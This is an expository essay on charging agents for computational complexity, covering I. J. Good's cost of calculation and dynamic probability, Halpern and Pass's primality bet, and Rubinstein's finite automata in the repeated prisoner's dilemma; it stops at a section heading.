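# Charging agents for the complexity of their strategies: from Good's costs of calculation to Halpern and Pass's Turing-machine games

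## The problem and the tools needed to state it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options whose results are uncertain. Game theory studies the same question when the results also depend on what other agents choose. Both usually assume that the agent picks the best option given its preferences and beliefs, however much calculation that takes. Since the 1950s, some statisticians, economists and computer scientists have tried to drop that assumption. One way is to include the cost of calculation in the agent's payoff, so that a strategy that takes longer to run or needs more memory has a lower payoff than a simpler strategy with the same result.

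Halpern and Pass (2014) introduce the problem in *Algorithmic Rationality* with a bet. A player receives a random odd number, n binary digits (bits) long, and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and passing pays $1 for certain. In standard game theory, the player should work out the answer and give it, whatever n is, because $2 is more than $1 and computation costs nothing. This is sensible for small numbers, but as n grows, most people would probably take the dollar, since at some point the computation costs more than the extra dollar it can earn.

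The point at which this happens is easy to find. Suppose a test costs c dollars to run and gives the wrong answer with probability e. A player who runs it and reports the result gets, on average,

2(1 − e) − 1000e − c = 2 − 1002e − c

dollars, against 1 for passing. The test beats passing only if

e ≤ (1 − c)/1002.

So a free test can err up to about once in 1,000 runs before passing becomes the better choice. If the test costs 50 cents, the largest tolerable e is about 0.0005, or one error in 2,000 runs. Once it costs a dollar, even a perfect test is no better than passing.

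A player can also do less calculation than a full test requires, and the expected payoffs are worked out in the same way. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and roughly 2.9/n of odd n-bit numbers are prime. A player who says "composite" without looking at the number is therefore wrong about 3% of the time at 100 bits, and loses some $27 on average. Beyond about 2,900 bits, this blind answer earns more than passing. (The example still holds, because the player has avoided the calculation.) Another option is to check only the last decimal digit. One in five large odd numbers ends in 5 and is therefore composite, so answering for those and passing on the rest earns an average of $1.20, less the cost of checking. Checking for divisibility by 3 and 7 as well raises the average to about $1.54, before costs. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe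 a similar compromise, a "quick-and-dirty" program that is usually right and passes if it has no answer after a fairly short time.

How convincing the bet is depends on the stakes. In an earlier version, *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) set both the prize for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one at $1,000, with $1 for passing as before. The break-even error is then (999 − c)/2000, so anyone even slightly more than half sure should answer, and a large random odd number is very probably composite. Passing therefore looks more like excessive caution than a sensible way to avoid computation. The 2014 stakes, a $1,000 penalty against a $1 gain, make a much better case for passing. The 2011 version also needs a player without a computer, as Halpern and Pass concede in a footnote, because fast tests for primes exist.

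The break-even formula assumes that the player knows c and e. Halpern and Pass relax this assumption in the 2011 paper by letting the player assign probabilities to how long a program will run and whether its answer is right. In their worked case, a right answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and the player loses 10 if the program runs past a deadline of 2^20 steps, about a million. A right answer that comes late therefore nets 0. If the player is sure the program answers correctly but gives it only a two-thirds chance of meeting the deadline, the expected value of running it is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0, or about 6.7, well above the 1 earned by passing.

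Probabilities like these are hard to reconcile with the standard theory, whose axioms require a person to be certain of every logical consequence of what they already know, including whether a given number is prime. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms for personal probability became the standard ones, pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Savage suspected that any attempt to allow for the cost of thinking within the theory would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. Halpern and Pass go ahead despite one odd result, which is that their player may give some probability to states of the world in which a composite number is prime.

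### Payoffs, games and equilibria

The calculation for the bet used *expected utility*, the average of an option's payoffs weighted by their probabilities. By this measure, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the gamble is worth nothing. Strictly, utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, but most examples in this literature use money instead.

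A *game* consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for every combination of strategies. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, give an example in which the cost of computing decides who wins. The first player names an n-bit number and the second tries to find its prime factors, receiving 1 from the first player on success and paying 1 on failure. If computing is free, the second player wins every time. If computing is costly and factoring is as hard as most computer scientists believe, the first player wins by naming a large random number.

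A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody gains by changing only their own. The stock example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or to defect. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| First defects | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

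Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or −3 rather than −5), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In an *epsilon-equilibrium*, a looser notion, no player can gain more than a small amount epsilon by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation in this table is an epsilon-equilibrium only if epsilon is at least 2, which is not small compared with a payoff of 3.

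Some games have no equilibrium in definite actions. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses to paper, and any other fixed choice can also be beaten. In equilibrium, each player uses a *mixed strategy*, which picks among definite actions at random with set probabilities, here one third each. The standard theory also treats this randomising as free.

A player's *type* is their private information, such as the hand of cards in a card game or the number handed over in the primality bet. A strategy is then a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every possible type. "Say prime if the number is prime, and composite otherwise" is such a rule, and in the standard theory a player can use it however much computation it requires. Halpern and Pass instead have players choose programs that take the type as input.

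It matters that the player chooses the program before seeing the number. For any one number, the best program prints the right word and stops, at almost no cost, but the player doesn't know in advance which word that is. Halpern and Pass work through a case with random odd numbers about a hundred bits long. A program that prints a fixed answer costs nothing, while any program that runs long enough to test for primes costs $2, which cancels the prize. The best program then passes on every number, even though for each number some program that costs nothing would have won the $2.

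### Machines and what they cost

The literature uses two models of a program. The simpler is the *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that changes state as it receives inputs. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, specifies such a machine by its set of states, its starting state, the action it plays in each state, and a rule for choosing the next state from the current one and the opponent's last move. A player who always cooperates needs one state. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two. A strategy that answers each defection with three rounds of punishment and then returns to cooperating needs at least four.

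Counting states in this way helps to analyze a set of strategies that is otherwise unmanageable. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman considers a prisoner's dilemma repeated a hundred times and observes that writing down just the number of available strategies would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Nearly all of these strategies are too complicated for anyone to describe, let alone follow.

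A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, and therefore a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot recognise primes of every length. Recognising them takes a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited memory. It reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape, and its running time is the number of steps it takes. One Turing machine for the bet prints "pass" and halts. Another divides the given number by 3, 5, 7 and so on up to its square root. For a prime of 100 bits that means several hundred trillion divisions, and every two further bits double the number of divisions.

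"Complexity" is the general word for whatever the theory charges for, and it can stand for quite different things. Halpern and Pass and Halpern and colleagues between them mention:

- the running time of the machine on a given input;
- the memory it uses on that input;
- the number of states it has, which was Rubinstein's measure;
- the length of the program;
- the difficulty of finding the program in the first place, since some methods come to mind more readily than others;
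- the cost of looking for a replacement for a strategy the player already has, together with any psychological cost of switching to it.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues add some more everyday examples, such as the price of software, the effort of developing a strategy, and the number of turns on a commuter's route.

The choice among these measures matters because they rank the same programs differently. Trial division is a short program that needs little memory but takes far too long. A program that looked the number up in a stored list of all primes below 2^100 could answer quickly, but the list would have more than 10^28 entries. The number of states and the length of a program are fixed before play begins, whereas running time varies with the input. Trial division stops at once on a multiple of 3 but runs to the end when the number is prime. A theory that attaches one fixed cost to each strategy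 can therefore use the number of states or the program length directly, but it has to average running time over the inputs.

### Simon's starting point and the positions that followed

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon called for a theory of choice fitted to the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have. Existing theory assumed an "economic man" who could calculate which course of action would bring the most preferred outcome he could attain. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex, and he used chess to show how well they can do without them. In the middle game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. Simon looked for a good move instead of the best one, and in each of two positions he needed to examine fewer than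 a hundred continuations. Someone selling a house can similarly set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it. Simon's name for this policy, satisficing, is still used.

Later writers who disagree with one another can all find support in Simon's article. Simon treats limits on computation as constraints on choice, like an animal's top running speed, which is close to the view of those who cap complexity. He also says that if payoffs and the cost of discovering alternatives could be measured in the same units, one could weigh them against each other and speak of an optimal degree of persistence. Those who charge for complexity later did roughly this. But Simon himself thought that the organism "does not in general know these costs", and that simpler models of rationality are useful for that reason.

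*Charging* subtracts a cost for complexity from the payoff and lets the agent maximise what is left. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1950s that a rational agent should count the cost of its own thinking, and Rubinstein, Ben-Sasson and colleagues, and Halpern and Pass each built a version of the charge into games. *Capping*, a line of work that Neyman began in 1985, forbids strategies above a set complexity and charges nothing for the rest. In the primality bet, a player capped at a million steps would use them all for the slightest gain in accuracy, whereas a player who is charged for steps stops when more of them would cost more than they add to the payoff. Those who follow Simon's argument about unknown costs reject optimisation under costs altogether and study rules of thumb that are good enough. These camps dispute whether games still have equilibria once computation is costly,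 whether anyone can measure the costs independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain, and whether the theory can guide people who design auctions or cryptographic protocols. They also dispute how to account for the cost of working out which machine is best, which both Rubinstein and Halpern and Pass acknowledge leaving out of their models.

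## Good: calculation as an act with costs and benefits

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who had first-hand experience of chess and computing. According to Banks's *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), Good was Cambridgeshire chess champion in 1939 and spent part of the war as the main statistician in Alan Turing's team at Bletchley Park, where the codebreakers used some of the first electronic computers.

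Good started from the ordinary theory of expected utility. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, treats probability as the logic of degrees of belief and of how experience may modify them. *Rational Decisions*, a lecture from September 1951 that Good published the next year, relates probability to rational behaviour, suggests a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates, and generalises the statistician Abraham Wald's theory of decisions. Wald's theory already included the cost of observations, such as what a factory pays for each light bulb it tests to learn about a batch, but not the cost of the calculations that follow, which Good later added. Good's argument is easiest to follow if we begin with evidence that costs nothing.

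### The value of free evidence

In 1967 Good published a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, in answer to a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Torsell (2024) reconstructs both the question and the answer in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer imagined someone thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that and many other relevant facts. Under the theory Ayer was attacking, a probability is a relation between a statement and a body of evidence, so both figures are correct. Ayer asked why the bettor should then prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that the bettor can expect to do at least as well with it as with the other.

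The numbers in this example are not Good's. Suppose a bet on Eclipse wins or loses €10, Eclipse has a 40% chance of winning, and the bettor does not yet know whether the champion will ride. Betting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −€2, so the bettor stays out. Now suppose the champion is as likely to ride as not, and Eclipse has a 70% chance with the champion and 10% without. A bettor who can find out for free will bet when the champion rides, which is worth €4, and stay out otherwise. This plan is worth €2 on average, while deciding now is worth nothing. If the two chances were 45% and 35%, the bettor would stay out either way, so finding out would bring neither gain nor loss.

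Good's proof covers every case of this kind. Let the agent choose among acts Aⱼ without knowing which of the hypotheses Hᵢ is true, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. Choosing now is worth

max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

If the agent first observes which of the outcomes Eₖ occurs, and then picks the best act in the light of it, the plan is worth

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × [max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ].

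Call the act that is best now A*. After any outcome, A* is still available, so the agent's best act has at least as high an expected utility as A*. The expected utility of A*, averaged over the outcomes, is the same as before the observation, because the probabilities P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) average out to P(Hᵢ). So the second quantity is never smaller than the first, and the two are equal only if some single act is best whatever the outcome.

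Savage had already reasoned this way in 1954. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes his remark that the person "is free to ignore the observation". Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the argument in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, states the proof's assumptions. Making the observation must not change the situation, as lighting a match to check that it is dry does by using up the match. The agent must also be certain of updating correctly and of choosing the best act afterwards. The first assumption is often doubtful for calculation, because thinking takes time. While a buyer works out what a house is worth, someone else may buy it.

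The proof also needs Savage's version of expected utility, in which the probability of each state of the world does not depend on which act the agent chooses. It fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. Skyrms shows this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, an evidential agent expects $600,000 from taking the opaque box alone and $401,000 from taking both. Now the predictor offers a free look inside the opaque box, and is just as accurate about people who get this offer. An agent who looks will take both boxes whatever is there, since it then knows what the opaque box holds and gains $1,000 by taking the other box too. But taking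 both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the evidential agent refuses to look. This problem does not arise in Savage's theory, which Good used.

### Why analysis is not free

Ayer had asked why people should use all the evidence they already have, whereas Good's theorem seems to be about whether to gather more. Good answered this objection in the same note. The evidence an agent already has is like a written record, and consulting the record is itself an observation. The theorem therefore applies to it, under the same condition that the cost of collecting and using the evidence, "although positive, can be ignored".

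That condition matters a great deal when the record is long. In the Eclipse example, information about the jockey is worth €2, so the bettor should not pay €3 for it. This is true whether the €3 goes on a telephone call, on the bettor's time spent reading old race cards, or on time spent working out what cards already read imply. Good's reply to Ayer therefore goes further than Ayer's question required. If using evidence is an act, an agent can do too much of it, and an agent who ignores available evidence may be perfectly rational.

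The theorem can be used to value the jockey information, but it always assigns the calculation a value of zero.

### Why ordinary probability gives calculation no value

The standard theory requires agents to be certain of every logical consequence, which philosophers call the problem of *logical omniscience*. The problem arises because the theory divides a total probability of 1 among the possible states of the world, and a mathematical truth holds in all of them. The millionth decimal digit of π is 1, so every rational agent must give that statement probability 1, even an agent who has never computed a digit of π.

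If we treat a calculation as one of Good's experiments, its outcome is already certain on the standard theory. The sum over outcomes therefore has one term, with probability 1, and observing the outcome before choosing is worth exactly as much as choosing now. Suppose somebody offers €10 for correctly naming the millionth digit of π. On the standard theory the offer is worth €10 to everyone, so any money spent on computing the digit is wasted. In practice, someone who doesn't know the digit can only guess, with a one in ten chance of winning.

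This is the background to Savage's worry in 1967 about the person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Bruno de Finetti, another founder of the theory of personal probability, was less worried. In a 1974 preface, reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, he allows uncertainty about things that a computation or a deduction would settle, when we are unwilling or unable to make the effort. Yuan (2016) begins *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* with the 10^100th digit of π, and expects readers to give each possible value a probability of about one tenth. Hardly anyone would find that unreasonable, but it is difficult to allow it without giving up the theory that made probabilities useful for decisions.

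The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a way to do so in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, also from 1967. He replaced logical possibility with personal possibility. Something is personally possible for someone if they do not know it to be false, and people do not know everything that follows from what they know. Someone who has never computed the digit can therefore treat all ten values as possible and give each of them some probability. Computing it rules out nine of the values, so their probabilities change although they have observed nothing new about the world. This makes one tenth a reasonable guess, but it does not determine how much effort the person should spend on computing the digit.

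### Dynamic probability

Good had a similar idea and added a cost for calculation. *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977) defines a *dynamic probability* as one that can change through calculation, without new data. One of Good's examples is the millionth digit of π. Before any calculation, each of the ten possible digits has a dynamic probability of 1/10. After a correct calculation, one of them has a probability close to 1.

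With dynamic probabilities, the theorem about evidence also gives sensible values for calculation. The outcomes Eₖ are now the possible results of the calculation. In the €10 bet, guessing is worth €1 and answering after a reliable calculation is worth €10, so the calculation is worth €9 before costs, and an agent should run it if it costs less than €9. A partial calculation also has value. If a method showed only whether the digit was odd or even, a guess would then win one time in five and be worth €2, so the method would be worth €1 before costs.

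Good proved the theorem for agents who learn by observing something and updating on it, but Skyrms shows that it requires much less. The agent may have no idea what form the new insight will take, and may intend only to sit and think. It only has to regard the thinking as a way of learning, which means that its present probability for a statement, on the supposition that thinking will leave it with probability r for that statement, must be r. The agent's expected future probability therefore equals its present one. The bet on π meets this requirement. A full calculation moves the probability of a 7 to 1 with a chance of one tenth and to 0 otherwise, which averages 0.1. Learning whether the digit is odd or even moves it to 0.2 or 0 with equal chances, which also averages 0.1. When the requirement holds, free thought, like free evidence, can never lower expected utility.

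The requirement excludes some people. Suppose an inventor gives a business plan a 30% chance of success, but knows from experience that an evening of thinking about it will end in 80% confidence whatever the plan's merits. Thinking can harm this inventor even when it is free.

A more serious objection is that dynamic probabilities expose the agent to certain loss. The standard argument for the probability axioms, which Wheeler sets out, is that a rational person's betting prices should never allow a set of bets on which the person loses whatever happens. Someone who gives each digit a probability of one tenth will pay 10 cents for a ticket that returns €1 if the millionth digit of π is 7. The digit is 1, so the ticket loses in every possible state of the world.

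The agent's prices are at least consistent with one another, since ten tickets, one for each digit, would cost €1 together and return exactly €1. To make a certain profit, the seller has to know which tickets lose, either by doing the calculation or by getting the result from someone who has. The agent is then in the same position as anyone who bets against a better-informed opponent, and stands to lose 10 cents. If computing the digit costs more than that, the agent loses less by occasionally buying a bad ticket than by always calculating first. The objection is stronger when the stakes are high or the seller can repeat the sale many times, but in those cases the calculation is also worth more, and Good's agent would do it.

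### Type 2 rationality

Good (1971) states his general principle in *46656 Varieties of Bayesians*, a letter to *The American Statistician*. He defines *type 2 rationality* as the recommendation to maximise expected utility "allowing for the cost of theorizing", and refers readers to a 1962 article, *How Rational Should a Manager Be?* The letter is partly a joke. Good lists eleven questions on which Bayesian statisticians differ, multiplies the numbers of possible answers to get 46,656 kinds of Bayesian, and remarks that some kinds must be empty because there are fewer statisticians than that. The first question is whether the statistician consciously recognises type 2 rationality.

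Two other answers in Good's letter show what type 2 rationality meant in practice. Good thought that people's judgments of probability are usually inequalities, such as "between 0.3 and 0.5", but often assumed a single number for simplicity, and justified this by type 2 rationality. Good was also willing to use non-Bayesian statistical methods as long as nobody had seen that they contradicted the axioms of probability. Under ordinary rationality, a contradiction would matter whether or not anyone had seen it. Good's agents revise their judgments as they notice conflicts among them, and can hope at most that their mature judgments are consistent.

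Some agents keep to ranges instead of single numbers. Wheeler, for example, would pay up to €10 for a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, but would sell it for no less than €90. Wheeler argues that free information can have negative value for such an agent, even when nobody else is involved. An agent who takes the shortcut of using single numbers never has this problem, but may be claiming more precision than they have.

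### What a program is worth

The 1977 paper also has a formula for the value of a program. Let x be an input that the program may receive, p(x) the probability of that input, and v the accuracy of the answer. Let u(x, v) be the value of an answer with that accuracy and c(x, v) the cost of computing it. The program is worth

Σₓ p(x) × max{0, max over v of [u(x, v) − c(x, v)]}.

For each input, the inner maximum picks the accuracy that leaves the most value after costs. The outer maximum lets the user leave the program off, for a net value of 0, when no level of accuracy is worth its cost.

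Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 and there are four equally likely inputs, on which a correct answer costs 2, 6, 9 and 15. The first two columns of results below compare a user who must run the program on every input with one who may decline. The last column adds a rough answer, worth 6 and costing 3 on any input.

| Cost of a correct answer | Must always run | May decline | May decline or take a rough answer |
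|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 15 | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 3.25 | 4.5 |

The option to decline raises the program's worth from 2 to 3.25, and the option of a rough answer raises it to 4.5. A user who can take the rough answer does so on the third and fourth inputs, even though computing the correct answer to the third would yield a net gain.

The formula assumes that the user can tell from the input what the answer will cost. Suppose instead that a user without the rough answer discovers the cost only by running the program, and can interrupt it at any time. Giving up after spending 9 yields (8 + 4 + 1 − 9)/4 = 1 on average, and giving up earlier yields less. The best policy is to run the program to the end, because a user who has spent 9 without result knows that spending another 6 will produce an answer worth 10. This user is therefore back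 to an average of 2, so the whole gain of 1.25 from being able to decline came from knowing the costs beforehand. A forecast of the running time would be worth up to 1.25 to this user, but making the forecast also takes calculation, and so does deciding whether to make it.

### When a chess program should stop

Chess suits Good's argument because the players have all the data from the start. With best play, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and enough calculation would show which. The ordinary probability that a position is a win for White is therefore always 0 or 1. But a chess program's estimate rises and falls as the program looks further ahead, so it has to be a dynamic probability.

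A chess program cannot look ahead along every line of play, so it has to decide which positions to analyse further and which to treat as endpoints. A simple program looks a fixed number of moves ahead everywhere. It sometimes stops in the middle of an exchange, after one side has captured a queen and just before the other captures one back, and misjudges the position badly. Good defines the *agitation* of a position as the amount by which further analysis can be expected to change its estimated value. Under his rule, the program multiplies the agitation by the probability that play will reach the position, and stops analysing when the product is too small to justify the effort.

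Suppose that further analysis of a position in the middle of an exchange would change its value by three pawns on average, but play has only a 2% chance of reaching it. The product is 0.06. A quiet position with an agitation of a fifth of a pawn and a 50% chance of arising has a product of 0.1. If the threshold is 0.08, the program analyzes only the second position further. Good's program stops when more analysis would not be worth its cost, whereas Simon stopped on finding a move that was good enough.

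The rule only approximates Good's own principle. His 1967 theorem implies that information has value only if it might change what the agent does, whereas agitation measures how much an estimate might change. For example, analysing the only legal move can't help a player choose, however agitated the positions that follow. Similarly, if one move is better than the rest by about a rook, analysis that might shift its value by a pawn is probably a waste of time, even if play is certain to reach the positions analysed.

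### Opponents and costs

Good's rule for chess requires the probability that play will reach a given position, which depends on the opponent's replies. An opponent who looks six moves ahead will avoid some positions that one who looks two moves ahead will enter. If the opponent is also deciding how much analysis is worth doing, that decision depends on what the program is likely to do. Good takes the probability as given, as he does p(x) in the formula for a program's worth. Neither the theorem nor the formula describes a game in which both players decide how much calculation is worth doing and each takes the other's decision into account.

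The theorem about free evidence does not carry over to such games. Wheeler shows this with an example from the game theorist Martin Osborne, which has two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses between a safe action, which yields 1 whatever happens, and a risky one, which yields 2 if Player 2 chooses "left" and 0 otherwise. Player 2 can also choose "middle" or "right". In one version of Osborne's payoffs, "left" yields Player 2 a payoff of 2 if Player 1 takes the risk and 0.2 if not. In one state, "middle" yields Player 2 3 if Player 1 takes the risk and 0.3 if not, while "right" yields 0. In the other state, the payoffs for "middle" and "right" are swapped.

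If neither player knows the state, "middle" and "right" each give Player 2 an average of only 1.5 if Player 1 takes the risk, or 0.15 if Player 1 plays safe. Player 2 therefore chooses "left", so Player 1 takes the risk and both get 2. If Player 2 learns the state, and Player 1 knows that Player 2 has learned it, Player 2 will pick whichever of "middle" and "right" pays 3 or 0.3. Player 1 therefore plays safe, and Player 2 gets 0.3. Learning the state, even for free, lowers Player 2's payoff by 1.7. The same thing would happen if the state were a remote digit of π and Player 2 computed it. Player 2 would do better with a computer that Player 1 knew was too slow to compute the digit, even if a faster one were free.

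Good also gives no rules for setting the costs. In his 1971 letter he does not say how to measure the cost of theorising, and his 1977 formula subtracts c from u, which assumes that both are in the same units. That assumption may be close enough to the truth for a statistician who pays for computer time by the hour. The cost is much harder to set for a chess program playing against the clock. A second spent on the current move costs whatever it would have been worth on a later one, and the program can estimate that only by spending more time on analysis.

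## Repeated games between automata: charging for states or capping them

Rubinstein's 1986 model of the prisoner's dilemma avoids having to set a fee for complexity by making the fee vanishingly small. Two players each choose a finite automaton to play an endless series of rounds for them. They compare automata by average payoff per round and prefer the one with fewer states only when the averages are equal, so a player would add a million states to gain one cent a round. Rubinstein describes this as the limiting case of a small maintenance fee, which a player pays every round for every state in the machine, including states the machine never enters.

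In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) sets the payoffs of a round at 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player can always secure an average of at least 1 by defecting in every round. If states cost nothing, the endless game has a huge number of equilibria. By the folk theorem, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least 1 is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. This remains true when the players must use finite automata, so that restriction makes little difference until states have a cost.

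### Threats that nobody carries out

The simplest way to sustain cooperation is the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. It needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. If both players use it, each earns 3 in every round. A player who defects gets 4 once and at most 1 in each later round, so neither can raise their average by switching strategies.

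But the two machines never leave their cooperative states, so either player can delete the punishment state and still earn 3 with a smaller machine. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium once states count, even slightly. If one player does delete the state, that player's machine cooperates whatever happens, and the opponent can earn 4 a round with a one-state machine that always defects. The best reply to that machine is also to defect, which leaves both players with 1. Tit for tat fails for the same reason, because two copies of it cooperate from the start and never reach the state that defects. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused states to the way social institutions, organisations and human abilities decay when people do not use them regularly.

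Cooperation can survive if the players use their punishment states at the start. In the 1998 book, Rubinstein describes a two-state machine that opens with a defection, then cooperates, and returns to its opening state if the other player defects during cooperation. Two such machines earn 1 each in the first round and 3 each in every later one. A player who defects later gets 4, but a round of mutual defection follows before the other machine cooperates again, so the player averages 2.5 over the two rounds instead of 3. Neither player can drop the opening state, because the other machine starts cooperating only after that player has defected.

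The 1986 paper also rules out this solution, because it allows players to replace their machines at any point in play. After the first round, neither player expects to need the opening state again, so both delete it and cooperation breaks down as before. Every state must therefore keep recurring. A machine can then punish only by jumping to another point in its regular cycle, and Rubinstein proves that this cannot deter every profitable defection from mutual cooperation.

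This leaves either permanent defection or a pattern in which the players take turns. In the simplest version, one player cooperates while the other defects, and they swap roles in the next round, so each averages 2. Rubinstein interprets the rounds as gifts. A player who does not receive the expected gift keeps defecting until it arrives. This threat needs no extra state, because every cycle already includes the state in which the player waits for a gift.

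### Which payoffs survive

Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, drop the stricter test and study ordinary Nash equilibria, in which players choose their machines once. They show that in equilibrium the two machines must have the same number of states. A player facing a machine with m states can be in at most m situations and needs only one best action for each, so m states are enough. This holds for both players, so neither machine can be larger than the other.

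Under the theorem, the players must also change their actions together. If one player takes the same action in two rounds, so does the other. Rubinstein explains this with two paratroopers, one of whom has to jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. Counting is hard in a noisy plane, so the second can watch the first and jump next. Similarly, suppose two players repeat a four-round cycle in which both cooperate for three rounds and only the second defects in the fourth. The first player cooperates in every round, so it doesn't need separate states to keep track of them. A smaller machine can produce the same play, so the original pair is not an equilibrium.

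In the prisoner's dilemma, an equilibrium can therefore mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or mix rounds in which only the first player defects with rounds in which only the second does, but it cannot combine the two patterns. Hernández and Solan (2014) chart the result in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, with one player's average payoff on each axis. The folk theorem allows every point in a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1). Abreu and Rubinstein's theorem allows only the points on two line segments, from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The four-round cycle above, which averages 2.25 for the first player and 3.25 for the second, lies in the quadrilateral but on neither segment. Full cooperation, at (3, 3), is still possible, but the players need an opening stretch of mutual defection to support it.

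Abreu and Rubinstein call the change a "striking discontinuity", because a charge too small to outweigh any gain in payoff still eliminates almost all the equilibria. Hernández and Solan show that this discontinuity depends on each player choosing a single machine. They let players pick machines at random and charge a positive amount c for each state, so that a player's utility is the average payoff minus c times the number of states. As c shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium payoffs again fill essentially the whole quadrilateral.

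Their construction starts with a punishment phase, as Abreu and Rubinstein's does, followed by a long "babbling" phase in which the players follow a set sequence of moves. The machines then reuse some of the babbling states to play the cycle that produces the desired payoffs. A reused state accepts two different moves from the opponent, so an opponent who knew which states were reused could exploit them. To prevent this, each player chooses the reused states at random. An opponent with a large enough machine could still discover them, but when each state has a positive price, such a machine costs more than it earns. The construction fails under Rubinstein's original preferences, because a player would then add as many states as needed for any gain in payoff.

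Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, questions the step in which players delete their punishment states. Chen's players simplify a machine only if the simpler one does not tempt another player to deviate. The grim strategy survives under this rule, because deleting the punishment state would tempt the opponent to defect. Whether the rule is reasonable depends on whether the opponent can detect the deletion. A country that disbands its army can expect its neighbours to notice. But when both machines cooperate in every round, neither player can observe whether the other's machine has a punishment state, so a player who deletes it has little to fear.

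What the players can observe also affects which threats need extra states. In another of Rubinstein's examples, the first player can take a safe payoff of 2, which leaves the second with 0, or can trust the second player. The second player then either honours the trust, for payoffs of 3 and 1, or betrays it, for 1 and 3. The players repeat this game forever and see only what actually happens. A second player who always honoured the trust would need only one state. The first player would then need only one state too, which always trusts and so cannot punish betrayal, and the second player would switch to betraying. In the only equilibrium, the first player takes the safe payoff every time, although both would prefer 3 and 1.

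### Charging for attention

Counting states leaves out the effort of watching the opponent. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, also count a machine's transitions, the arrows that lead from one state to the next. In the version in Rubinstein's 1998 book, players care first about their average payoff, then the number of states, and last the number of transitions.

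This small addition removes cooperation completely. One two-state machine defects first and then cooperates, and it has four transitions because each state responds differently to cooperation and defection. Another two-state machine defects once and then cooperates whatever the opponent does, so it needs only two transitions. Both play identically against an opponent who follows the expected path, so the player prefers the second machine. The opponent can then defect forever without punishment.

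The general proof is similar. In equilibrium, each machine has exactly as many transitions as states, so each state has only one transition out of it and the machine ignores the opponent's moves. Since a player's action has no effect on what the opponent does later, each action has to be the best one for that round alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect in every round, which rules out even the exchange of gifts.

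The effect of a complexity charge depends on whether it applies to the transitions a machine has or to those it makes. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, Ho simulated a population of automata that evolved by survival of the fittest in a game with a fixed number of rounds. The population mostly defected at first but came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalised machines for their size, but a penalty for switching states often did not have this effect. This is to be expected, because a machine that keeps cooperating with a cooperator can stay in one state and so incurs little penalty.

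### Machines too small to count the rounds

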